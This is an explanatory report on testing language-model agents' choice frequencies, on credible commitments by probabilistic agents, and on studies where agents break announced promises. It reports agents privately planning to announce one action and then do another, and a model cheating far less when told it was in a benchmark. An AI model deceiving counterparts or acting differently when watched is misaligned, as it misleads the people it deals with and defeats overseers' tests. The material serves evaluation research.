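The 60,000 coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. That is more than any of the three models could process at once, so the total must count much of the text more than once. An agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model after every tool call, and these agents averaged 31 calls per run.

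The repetition makes the price hard to state as a single figure, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. If all 426,000 tokens were ordinary input, a run would cost $3.41. If 400,000 came from the cache, 16,000 were new input and 10,000 were output, it would cost about $0.61, not counting any charge for storing text in the cache. The second split is hypothetical, but probably closer to the cost of running a well-built agent.

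| Test | Runs | Mostly cached | No caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario, margin of 10 points | 100 | $61 | $340 |
| One scenario, margin of 3 points | 1,000 | $610 | $3,400 |
| Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,800 | $10,000 |
| Detecting a 1-point difference between two coding agents | 36,000 | $22,000 | $123,000 |
| Repeating the whole study | 60,000 | $36,000 | $205,000 |

These figures assume that Fable 5.2 would use as many tokens as the agents in the study, some of which ran on much weaker models. The researchers ran two of their three models on their own hardware. The 40,000 runs on these two models took about 3,500 hours of processor time on A100s, an older data-centre chip, or about five minutes per run.

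Simple questions are far cheaper. At the same prices, 1,000 one-token answers to a 250-token prompt would cost about $2, and 1,000 answers with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each would cost about $42. Batch processing, where the provider returns the replies later, can lower the cost further. Anthropic offered it at half price for the previous generation of models. It suits separate questions better than agents, which need each reply before taking the next step.

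Even short questions become expensive when an experiment has many conditions. To save money, Foster collected 10 replies per prompt variant from the commercial models instead of 40. This doubled the margin of error at 50%, pooled over 12 variants, from 4.5 to 9 points, which was still precise enough to show that choosing Top 95% of the time is far from the equilibrium of 50%. For a single variant, ten replies give a margin of 31 points, so the commercial models' results are much weaker evidence about the effect of any particular wording.

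### Reading the probabilities directly

When an agent answers with a single token and the service reports token probabilities, one call can replace thousands of runs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to test 100,000 sets of standing instructions. For each set, they read off the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick the bad option in two-option questions, such as whether to seek more power. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect behaviour in open-ended situations. For free text, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is just as quick but misses every reply that gives the same information in other words.

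The method also fails when the agent would normally reason first. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 chose Top half the time when it answered immediately and almost always when it reasoned. The immediate probability, though extremely precise, would have been a poor estimate of how often the agent chooses Top after reasoning.

A tester could let the agent finish its reasoning and then read the probability of the final token. This method is valid but saves few runs. In the earlier made-up example, where the reasoning leads to either a 98% or a 2% chance of A, it reduces the variance by only about 9%, because most of the variation comes from the reasoning. The tester would still need about 91 runs to match the precision of 100 ordinary ones.

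Forcing an answer partway through the reasoning saves more tokens, but the tester then measures what the agent would do if interrupted, which may be quite different from what it does when left to finish. In the grid game that Okcu and colleagues studied, the most likely move changed six times on average before it settled.

A better use of unfinished runs is to continue those that seem more likely to end in a rare event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this by regularly moving the sampling budget to such unfinished texts. When a method like this copies a text, it has to divide the text's probability among the copies to keep the estimate correct. If a text with a 1% probability becomes ten copies, each counts as 0.1%. Liu, Didier and colleagues use the model's internal activity to choose which texts to copy,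 so a tester needs access to more than the model's replies.

### Stopping early

Testers can save runs by stopping once the result is clear, but an ordinary confidence interval is designed for a number of runs fixed in advance. Suppose an agent chooses option A exactly half the time, and the tester checks after every 10 runs, up to 100, whether the simple 95% interval excludes 50%. About 25% of the time, the tester will wrongly conclude that the agent has a preference, because each check adds another chance of error. With a single check after 100 runs, this would happen about 6% of the time.

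*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and *CELEUS* (2026) address this problem with intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same number of runs, so a tester who will do exactly 100 runs is better off with the ordinary interval.

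Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. By default, it stops when a 97% Bayesian interval is less than 5 points wide, or when more data barely narrows it. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points.

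The savings were smaller, at 59% to 84%, for yes-or-no results, which are the kind that choice frequencies use. Getting a 5-point interval around a frequency of 50% takes nearly 1,900 independent runs, so stopping much earlier gives a wider interval. In a simulation by Pilditch, the yes-or-no model's intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, when they should have done so 94% of the time.

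Rare behaviour is a bigger problem because the interval narrows quickly when the behaviour hasn't appeared. A single scenario would reach the 5-point width after about 70 runs, but a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs has about a 50% chance of not appearing by then. The tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the measured rate is below 1%, which raises the number of runs needed to about 350. This is still far too few for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

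### Estimating rare behaviour

To estimate rarer behaviour, a tester can make it more common and then correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered the internal activity of models to make harmful replies more likely, and sampled from these altered versions. If an altered model gives a reply x with probability q(x) and the original gives it with probability p(x), the estimate from k replies is

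(1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A reply that the alteration made 100 times as likely counts as one hundredth of a reply.

The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of harmful replies as low as around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

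The altered model has to produce all the important kinds of harmful reply. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces a kind that the original model gives more often, a single reply of that kind can have an enormous weight and dominate the estimate. If none appears, the estimate will probably be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal this. Long agent runs make the problem worse because small differences in probability multiply over thousands of tokens. The method also requires control over the model itself, which users of commercial models don't have.

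Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from behaviour that is common enough to measure. They measure the probability of the behaviour for each of several hundred prompts, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores should rise by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so they fit a straight line to the top ten and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

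Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 produces it 1% of the time. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce the behaviour 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 will produce it 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any of 90,000 prompts would lead a model to give dangerous information. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all combinations of sample sizes. In the two-option tests, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average for questions where the model had not favoured the bad option under any of the instructions tried so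 far.

These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but not to guarantee that it will occur fewer than ten times a year. The fit depends on only ten prompts, and the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution, but people trying to misuse a model may change their prompts to get around its refusals.

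The approach is also expensive for agents, because the tester has to know each prompt's probability before extrapolating. When Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities by sampling complete replies, they used 10,000 prompts with at least 100 replies each, or at least a million replies in total. At $0.61 per run, a million agent runs would cost about $610,000.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, without access to the model's internals, how likely a severe behaviour is when prompts come from a stated distribution. The estimate is only as relevant as that distribution. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be less useful than rough estimates for many.

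### What to report

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing an "evaluation card" with each result. The card lists the benchmark and its difficulty level, the agent's model version, tools and sampling settings, the number of trials and how their seeds were set, the scoring rules, and the known limitations. It also gives accuracy with a 95% interval, the intraclass correlation, and the standard error between questions.

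A report of choice frequencies needs a few more details, because small changes to a scenario can have large effects:

- the full text of the scenario, including standing instructions and anything the agent had already read, and how the tester chose the scenarios
- every prompt variant, with the order and labels of the options, and separate counts for each variant
- the count for each option, with refusals, unreadable replies and cut-off runs counted separately
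- the number of scenarios and of runs per scenario, and whether each run started afresh in an identical environment
- the dates of the runs, since a provider may update a model without notice
- the type of interval, whether it allows for differences between scenarios, and the rule for when to stop
- who or what classified the choices, and how often a check found mistakes

"The agent chose A 70% of the time" omits nearly all of this information. A more useful report would give the counts (A in 14 of 20 fresh runs, B in the other six, and no invalid replies) and the 95% Wilson interval for A, 48% to 85%. It would also mention that the tester used one wording, always listed A first, and fixed the number of runs in advance. Readers could then see that the order of the options might explain the result, and that another 20 runs should list B first.

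Publishing the record of every run is better still. Readers can then recalculate the intervals, look for differences between variants that the tester didn't consider, and check whether the one deletion in 3,000 runs was really a deletion.

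## Can an agent that chooses with probabilities make a credible commitment?

Suppose a buyer's agent promises to pay a supplier after delivery, and tests show that it keeps promises like this in 95% of runs. Before shipping, the supplier has to decide whether 95% is good enough and whether anything would stop the buyer from lowering it.

An agent is committed to an action if it or its deployer has made acting otherwise impossible or disadvantageous. The commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe the agent will act as announced.

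### The power to bind oneself

Bargainers can gain by giving up options, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Calling $16,000 a final offer won't convince the seller, who knows that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

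The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't undo it, for instance by paying the third party a small sum to release the buyer.

A promise also needs something to make it credible. Schelling describes the right to be sued as the power to make a promise, since few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. A kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner may be unable to do so safely, because the prisoner has no way to guarantee that they'll stay silent.

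A language model's announcement doesn't bind the model. If an agent writes "I will pay on delivery", the sentence becomes part of the text it reads later and may make payment more likely, but the agent can still decide not to pay.

### Committing to a probability

An agent can also commit to a probability for each action instead of to a single action. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first and the other responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) examines leaders who commit to a distribution over actions. The leader must be unable to back out of the commitment.

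One of Schelling's games shows how this can pay. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Row plays Bottom | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Row does better with Bottom whatever Column does. Column expects this and plays Right, so Row gets 2. If Row commits to Top, Column plays Left, and Row gets 2 again.

Now suppose Row commits to playing Bottom with probability b. Column's average payoffs are

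Left: 4(1 − b)

Right: (1 − b) + 2b = 1 + b

Suppose Row commits to playing Bottom with probability b. Column prefers Left as long as b is below 60%, and Row then earns 2 + b on average. With b just under 60%, Row gets almost 2.6, which is more than it could get by committing to either action alone.

Row's best commitment is at the edge of what Column will accept. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is typical. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a single action or an unstable mixture.

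A commitment at the edge, where a small change in the probabilities would change the follower's response, is risky if the follower has to estimate those probabilities. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied followers who see a limited number of the leader's past choices and respond to the observed shares. They proved that in most games where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, even slight uncertainty of this kind reduces the value of the best mixed commitment.

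Suppose Column sees 100 of Row's past choices. If Row plays Bottom exactly 60% of the time, Column will see more than 60 Bottoms in 46% of cases and will then play Right. Row's average payoff falls to about 2.1, barely better than committing to one action. If Row plays Bottom only 50% of the time, Column sees more than 60 Bottoms in 2% of cases, and Row averages about 2.5. Muthukumar and Sahai recommend leaving this kind of margin between the commitment and the point where the follower would switch actions. The margin can be smaller when the follower sees more choices.

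### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat can also be too big, and an agent can make it smaller by threatening to act only with some probability. An agent gives something up when its promise succeeds, but with a threat it does so when the threat fails and has to be carried out.

Suppose the target of a threat gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat without being punished, and −4 if punished. The threatener gets 1 if the target complies, 0 if the target defies and goes unpunished, and −12 if it carries out the punishment. If punishment follows defiance with probability t, the target expects (1 − t) − 4t from defying, so any t above 20% deters it.

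But the threat may still fail, perhaps because the target misunderstood it. If the chance of failure is 10%, the threat is worth 0.9 − 1.2t to the threatener, where t is the probability of punishment if the threat fails. Threatening certain punishment is then worth −0.3, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening punishment with a probability just above 20% is worth about 0.66.

A threat is hard to make credible when carrying it out, after the target has defied it, would only hurt the threatener. Schelling points out that someone who says they "may" act admits that they have kept the power to decide, and the target can guess what they will prefer. The threat is more credible if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. Few people would believe a passenger who threatened to tip over a boat unless the other passenger rowed. But if the first passenger starts rocking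 the boat, it might tip over whether they want it to or not. Schelling used this idea to explain why even a small war between nuclear powers can deter, since neither side can be sure of keeping it small.

An agent whose choices vary between runs doesn't automatically make this kind of threat. The target cares how often the agent would punish defiance, and once defied, the agent may decide to let the matter drop in nearly every run. Telling the agent to punish 20% of the time probably wouldn't help much either, since the models that Foster tested without a random number tool nearly always took the more likely option. A 20% threat needs a random device that triggers the punishment without giving the agent another choice.

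### A loan to a robot

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, asked whether people would cooperate more with an AI agent if they could check its probabilities first. In their main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
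| Alice trusts it | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability p, Alice's average profit from trusting it is

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

This is positive when p is above 100/120, or 83.3%. If Alice can't check the robot, Bob does best with one that always defects, so she walks out.

Now suppose that for $2,000 Alice can learn the robot's probability of cooperating, though not what it will do on this occasion. A robot that always cooperates earns Bob $20,000, but one that cooperates 99% of the time earns him more on average, because Alice will still trust it. Bob can keep lowering the probability to 85%, where Alice's average profit just covers the cost of the check. He can go even lower, because she has already spent the $2,000 by the time she decides whether to trust the robot. At 83.3%, Bob averages $33,300 and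 Alice averages no return on her $2,000.

Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't pay for the check. If she trusted the robot without checking, Bob would replace it with one that always defects. So she walks out, as she would if no check existed.

Bob can commit to a probability in this game. If Alice could see that probability for free, he could offer slightly more than 83.3% and she would accept. But she has to pay to check it, and Bob has a reason to keep almost all the gains, which leaves her with no reason to pay, so cooperation collapses. Making the check cheaper doesn't solve this unless it is free. Bob could pay for the check himself, but Kovařík and colleagues note that Alice would then be tempted to check less thoroughly and keep some of the money.

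The argument assumes that Alice always does what is best for her after the check. If she could commit to rejecting any robot that sometimes defects, Bob would have a reason to build one that never does. But she would then have to turn down a profitable deal with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob may not believe she would do it, so Alice has a commitment problem too.

### Predicting the exact action

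Cooperation can survive if the check reveals what the robot will do, including the result of any random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this case with a similar game. Alice and a company called Bobble each earn $25,000 if Bobble's AI cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. The check costs $7,000.

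The check saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so it pays for itself if this happens at least 7% of the time. If Bobble defected less often, Alice would stop checking, and Bobble could then profit by defecting more. If it defected more often, she would always check, and defecting would earn Bobble nothing. In equilibrium, Bobble therefore defects 7% of the time.

Alice, in turn, has to check often enough to keep Bobble from always defecting. She checks five times out of six, so defecting earns Bobble $150,000 only one time in six. That averages $25,000, the same as cooperating. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both would get nothing if she walked out.

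A cheaper check would make Bobble defect less often, but it wouldn't make Alice check more often. If a check cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time.

If a check costs $2,000, the same calculation gives a defection rate of 2% for Bob's robot. Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000. Bob could hide a few defections behind a good average when Alice could see only the robot's probability, but now that she can see the exact action, she refuses the loan whenever a check shows that the robot would defect.

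### When Alice can trust a little

In another version of Bob's game, Alice has an option between full trust and walking out. She can route the money through a safer but more heavily taxed bank. If she does, both sides earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and it can steal only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell which option she has chosen.

Partial trust gives Alice an average of 10p − 25(1 − p), or 35p − 25. She prefers full trust when

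120p − 100 > 35p − 25

which means that p has to be above 75/85, or about 88%. Below this rate she would switch to partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he no longer wants to go all the way down to 83.3%. At 88%, full trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average. She now has a reason to pay for a cheap check.

In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob mostly uses the 88% robot but sometimes replaces it with one that always defects. Alice sometimes checks and otherwise trusts partially. If a check costs $2,000, Bob uses the defecting robot 8% of the time, because checking then saves Alice an average of 0.08 × $25,000, which equals the cost of the check. She checks 31% of the time, which makes the two robots equally profitable for Bob. On average, Alice earns about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

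Kovařík and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. The negative result is that seeing an agent's probabilities adds no equilibrium that is better for both players if the agent observes the other player's move before it acts, because it can then treat each move differently. For example, if Bob's robot could detect partial trust, it could always defect when Alice trusts it partially and cooperate 83.3% of the time when she trusts it fully. Alice would have no useful middle option, and the two would again fail to cooperate.

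The check can help both players when some intermediate level of trust offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does, and full trust is valuable enough to the agent's owner. In Bob's game, Alice risks $5 for each dollar she could gain with full trust, but only $2.50 with partial trust.

The check can also help when the players have to choose a joint project as well as trust each other. If they prefer different projects, Alice can use the check to learn which one Bob's robot will pursue, so it is useful to her even if Bob lowers the cooperation rate as far as he can.

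For other games, there is no simple rule for when such a check helps, and working it out is provably computationally hard in general. Every equilibrium that existed without the check still exists with it, so Alice and Bob could still end up with no deal even in a game where a better outcome is possible.

### How much does a kept promise prove?

Most customers can see only whether an agent has kept its promises, not the probabilities behind its choices. One kept promise is weak evidence of how often the agent keeps them. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each promise will keep half of them on average, so one kept promise only doubles the odds that an agent is perfectly reliable rather than a coin tosser.

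By the rule of three, ruling out a defection rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a defection. Whether a customer needs this much evidence depends on the stakes. Someone who gains G if the agent cooperates and loses L if it defects should trust it when

p > L / (L + G)

With $20,000 to gain and $100,000 to lose, Alice only has to rule out defection rates above 16.7%, which takes 17 runs without a defection. If she stood to lose $1.98 million for the same gain, she would have to rule out rates above 1%, which takes 300.

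Sampling can also change what Bob chooses to build. Suppose Alice runs the robot 17 times and walks out if it defects even once. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time passes this test 84% of the time and earns Bob about $17,500 on average, less than the $20,000 he gets from one that always cooperates. Even a test of four runs would make full cooperation his best choice. But this only works if Alice sticks to her rule. After 16 cooperations and one defection, her best estimate of the robot's cooperation rate is 94%, and trusting it would earn her about $13,000 on average, so Bob may reasonably suspect that she'll make an exception.

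It is also hard to tell whether an agent has broken a promise about probabilities. One defection disproves a promise to cooperate every time, but it takes many more to disprove a promise to defect at most 1% of the time. An agent that defects at exactly that rate has about an 8% chance of defecting at least three times in 100 deals. Until the evidence is strong, Bob can blame the defections on bad luck.

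### Building a reputation for a rate

Over many deals, an agent can still become known for how often it makes each choice. In 1992 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a patient player facing a long series of short-sighted opponents can do almost as well as if it had publicly committed to its best mixed strategy. The opponents don't have to observe the strategy, as long as they start out thinking there is some chance the player is committed to it.

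Suppose Bob's customers think there is a 10% chance that his robot cooperates 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that it cooperates only half the time. They expect it to cooperate in 54% of deals, far below the 83.3% they need. After 11 deals in which it cooperates ten times and defects once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it cooperates 90% of the time to 89%. The defection slowed the increase, but customers now expect cooperation in 86% of deals, so they should trust the robot.

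Muthukumar and Sahai point out that the classic results describe what happens as the number of interactions goes to infinity. After a finite number of interactions, a leader has only a partial reputation.

In Alice's situation, the robot also never builds a record if early customers walk out, because nobody sees what it would have done. Schelling's remedy for mistrust is to divide a large deal into small ones. Alice could lend $10,000 at a time, so that she never risks more than that at once, and stop if the robot steals any of it. Bob would then lose future profits by stealing early.

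The last loan is still a problem because Bob has no future profits to protect. If Alice expects him to steal the last of ten loans, she won't make it. That gives him a reason to steal the ninth, and so on back to the first. Small steps work better when neither side knows which deal will be the last.

### The agent that was tested

A good record is useful only if the next deal is with the same agent. The record shows how one configuration behaved, and Bob or his provider can change the configuration without changing the robot's name.

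The agent may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In their analysis of exact prediction, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell whether someone is simulating it or can't act on that knowledge. This assumption may not hold for current models. In peralice's test, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

If the defection rate of Bob's robot shifted by the same amount, Alice would measure 93% cooperation and expect an average profit of $11,600. In real deals the robot would cooperate 66% of the time, and she would lose $20,800 on average. More test runs would make her more confident in the wrong number. She would need test runs that the robot can't distinguish from real deals, or records of deals it has already completed.

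### Outside enforcement

Courts and contracts can make promises credible without changing how the agent chooses. Bob earns $80,000 more when his robot defects than when it cooperates, so if each defection carries a penalty above $80,000, his best choice is to build a robot that always cooperates. If only half the defections are detected, the penalty must exceed $160,000.

Compensation can also remove Alice's need to know how often the robot cooperates. If Bob deposits $100,000 with a third party, who pays it to Alice when the robot defects, she breaks even on a defection and profits when the robot cooperates. She can therefore trust it as long as its probability of cooperating is above zero. If the robot still defects by accident in 1% of deals, Bob pays an average of $1,000 per deal, which he can treat as a business expense.

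All of this requires someone to show that the robot defected. That is easy when $100,000 disappears, but much harder when an agent has promised to make its best effort or to keep a secret. Schelling notes that people often have to base an agreement on something they can observe instead of what they care about, as when an employer pays for sales rather than effort. An agent may then meet the contract's terms without doing what the other side wanted. Enforcement also fails if Bob has no assets or is beyond the reach of the courts.

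### Fixed programs

Another approach is to take the decision away from the language model. The agent could negotiate the terms, and a simple program could then hold the money and release it when a delivery record arrives. If neither side can alter the program, the agent's choice distribution no longer affects payment.

Fixing the model itself would achieve much less, because its choices would still vary between runs. The other side also needs proof that the program it inspected is the one that will run.

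A program that nobody can override will also carry out its mistakes. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. This made retaliation more credible, but it would have left little chance to stop a launch triggered by error. In ordinary business, such a program might withhold payment because of a typing error in the delivery record. If two companies each deploy a program that accepts no less than 60% of a shared profit, the companies will never reach a deal.

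### A disclosed seed

If a provider uses deterministic serving and discloses the seed, others can predict exactly what the agent will do. Alice can then check the robot's next action instead of its probability, which makes cooperation possible in the basic loan game.

To simulate the agent's choice before it acts, the predictor needs everything that an exact replay requires. If the agent consults a live web page or receives an unexpected message, the simulated run and the real one may differ.

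Bob also has to fix the seed before he knows the details of the deal, or let Alice help choose it. Otherwise, he can try different seeds until one produces the action he wants. If the robot defects in 10% of runs, finding a seed that makes it defect takes ten attempts on average.

Being fully predictable can also hurt an agent. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors knows the random seed the agent uses to choose its moves, the opponent wins every game. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Bob, an agent that protects its profits with a randomly generated password. If Alice can predict the password, she can steal the money, so Bob refuses to deal with her. They prove that in some games, letting Alice see Bob's probabilities helps both players, while letting her predict Bob's exact actions doesn't.

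Bob can avoid some of this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed in advance and revealing the seed later. Alice can then check that he didn't switch seeds. But she can't predict the robot's action from the fingerprint, so it doesn't help her decide whether to accept the next deal.

### Verifiable random draws

When an agent commits to acting with a certain probability, it and the other party can generate the random number together. Each picks a long secret number at random and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. They then reveal both numbers, add them and take the last two digits to get a draw from 0 to 99. If the agreed probability is 20%, the agent acts on any draw below 20. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other chose its number at random. Whoever reveals second could work out that they have lost and refuse to reveal their number, so the agreement has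 to treat a refusal as a loss.

The random draw must also determine the agent's action. Some of Foster's models did not use an available random number tool when there was a reason to prefer one action, so the surrounding software should carry out the result of the draw without letting the model choose again.

A perfect randomiser would let Bob prove that his robot cooperates 83.3% of the time, but Alice gains nothing at that rate, so the loan still wouldn't be worthwhile for her if she had to pay to verify the randomiser. Verifiable draws are more useful when the probability itself makes the commitment work, as with an audit rate that a company has announced to its suppliers.

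## Do language-model agents do what they announce?

Suppose a buyer's agent breaks 5% of its promises to pay. If it breaks them at random, a supplier can raise its prices by about 5% to cover the loss. If it breaks them only on the largest orders, the same 5% could ruin the supplier, and a good record on small orders would give no warning.

If an agent breaks promises through random slips, it should do so about equally often whatever it stands to gain, and it should usually keep its promise when the same scenario is run again. If it instead follows a policy of breaking promises when it benefits, the breaks should depend on the incentives and recur when the scenario is repeated. The agent's reasoning may also mention the break in advance.

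### Breaks that were already in the plan

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would say about it. The agents then announced their actions one after another. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action. Announcements were free, and the rules didn't penalise agents for breaking them.

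In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the diner, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner gains $3 if all five order the cheap dish, and $2 if all five order the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, because the five split the extra $6. So each diner does better with the expensive dish, whatever it has announced.

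The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks where the announcement already differed from the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
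| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing empties a lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: everyone loses if nobody volunteers | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods: contributions help the group but cost the giver | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

A fixed rate of random slips can't explain these results. Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, depending on the game, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the breaks were planned, meaning that the agent planned one action, announced the other, and then did what it had planned.

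Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link, a game where breaking its word would have cost it money. All five agents announced and made the maximum effort in every round, and each earned $5. An agent that lowered its effort by one step would have earned $4. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Claude would do when it could earn more by breaking its word.

Agents can often break their announcements without exploiting each other. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they averaged $2.99, almost the most the group could earn. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned $2.00. Once others notice the pattern, an agent that does the opposite of what it announces 98% of the time is as predictable as one that keeps its word 98% of the time.

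### Unplanned breaks

The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of the breaks were planned. In this game, a volunteer gets nothing. If someone volunteers, each player who didn't gets $1. If nobody does, each player loses $5.

These breaks may still be responses to other agents rather than random slips. An agent might sincerely announce that it will volunteer, then decide it doesn't need to after someone else offers. GPT-5.2's rate of breaking rose from 10% in the first round to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on, which suggests that it was responding to what the others did. To check this, an experimenter could freeze the game after the announcements and rerun the final choice many times. If GPT-5.2 usually withdrew when someone else had offered, and rarely otherwise, it would be following a rule it hadn't written down.

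Such a rule works badly when everyone follows it. In the first round, 60% of the Claude agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 groups, so every agent lost $5. The same thing happened with Llama, although 98% of its agents had promised to volunteer.

### What a written plan can reveal

The plans are better evidence than the actions alone, but a plan is also text the model generated, and it may leave out what caused the choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as self-reported premeditation.

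The prompts may also have strengthened the link between plans and actions. Agents saw their private plan again when they made their final choice, and may have followed it because they were shown it, much as agents in a grid game studied by Okcu and colleagues usually followed a sentence added to their reasoning. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which might have suggested that the two could differ. An experimenter could test the plan's influence by hiding it in some runs and replacing it with a different plan in others.

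In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second. In Public Goods, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke fell from 97% to 5% over ten rounds. These changes don't depend on how one interprets the plans, and they are hard to explain as slips.

But more honest announcements didn't always mean more cooperation. Claude's agents averaged about $2.00 in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, so they must have ordered the expensive dish almost every time. They had mostly stopped claiming that they would order the cheap one, which made their choices easier to predict but didn't save the diners any money.

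Agents from different developers may also treat announcements differently. When one Llama agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in this game, it earned $0.82 per round and the others earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama relied on announcements that the other models treated as non-binding. That explanation is doubtful because when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents.

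### Announcements the agent didn't choose

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on single-round versions of the same six games. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In this study, the researchers assigned each agent's announcement. The prompt told the agent what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had said, then asked what it would do. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements so that all the models faced the same temptations. This separates willingness to break a promise from skill at choosing what to promise.

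The method also assigns promises that the agent would never have made. An agent that chooses its own announcement can avoid promising an action it wouldn't choose. The researchers argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too, but the repeated games show that this can vary by game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its own announcements in Weakest Link, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of the ones assigned to it in the single-round version. Because these are different models, assigning the promises may not be the only cause of the difference.

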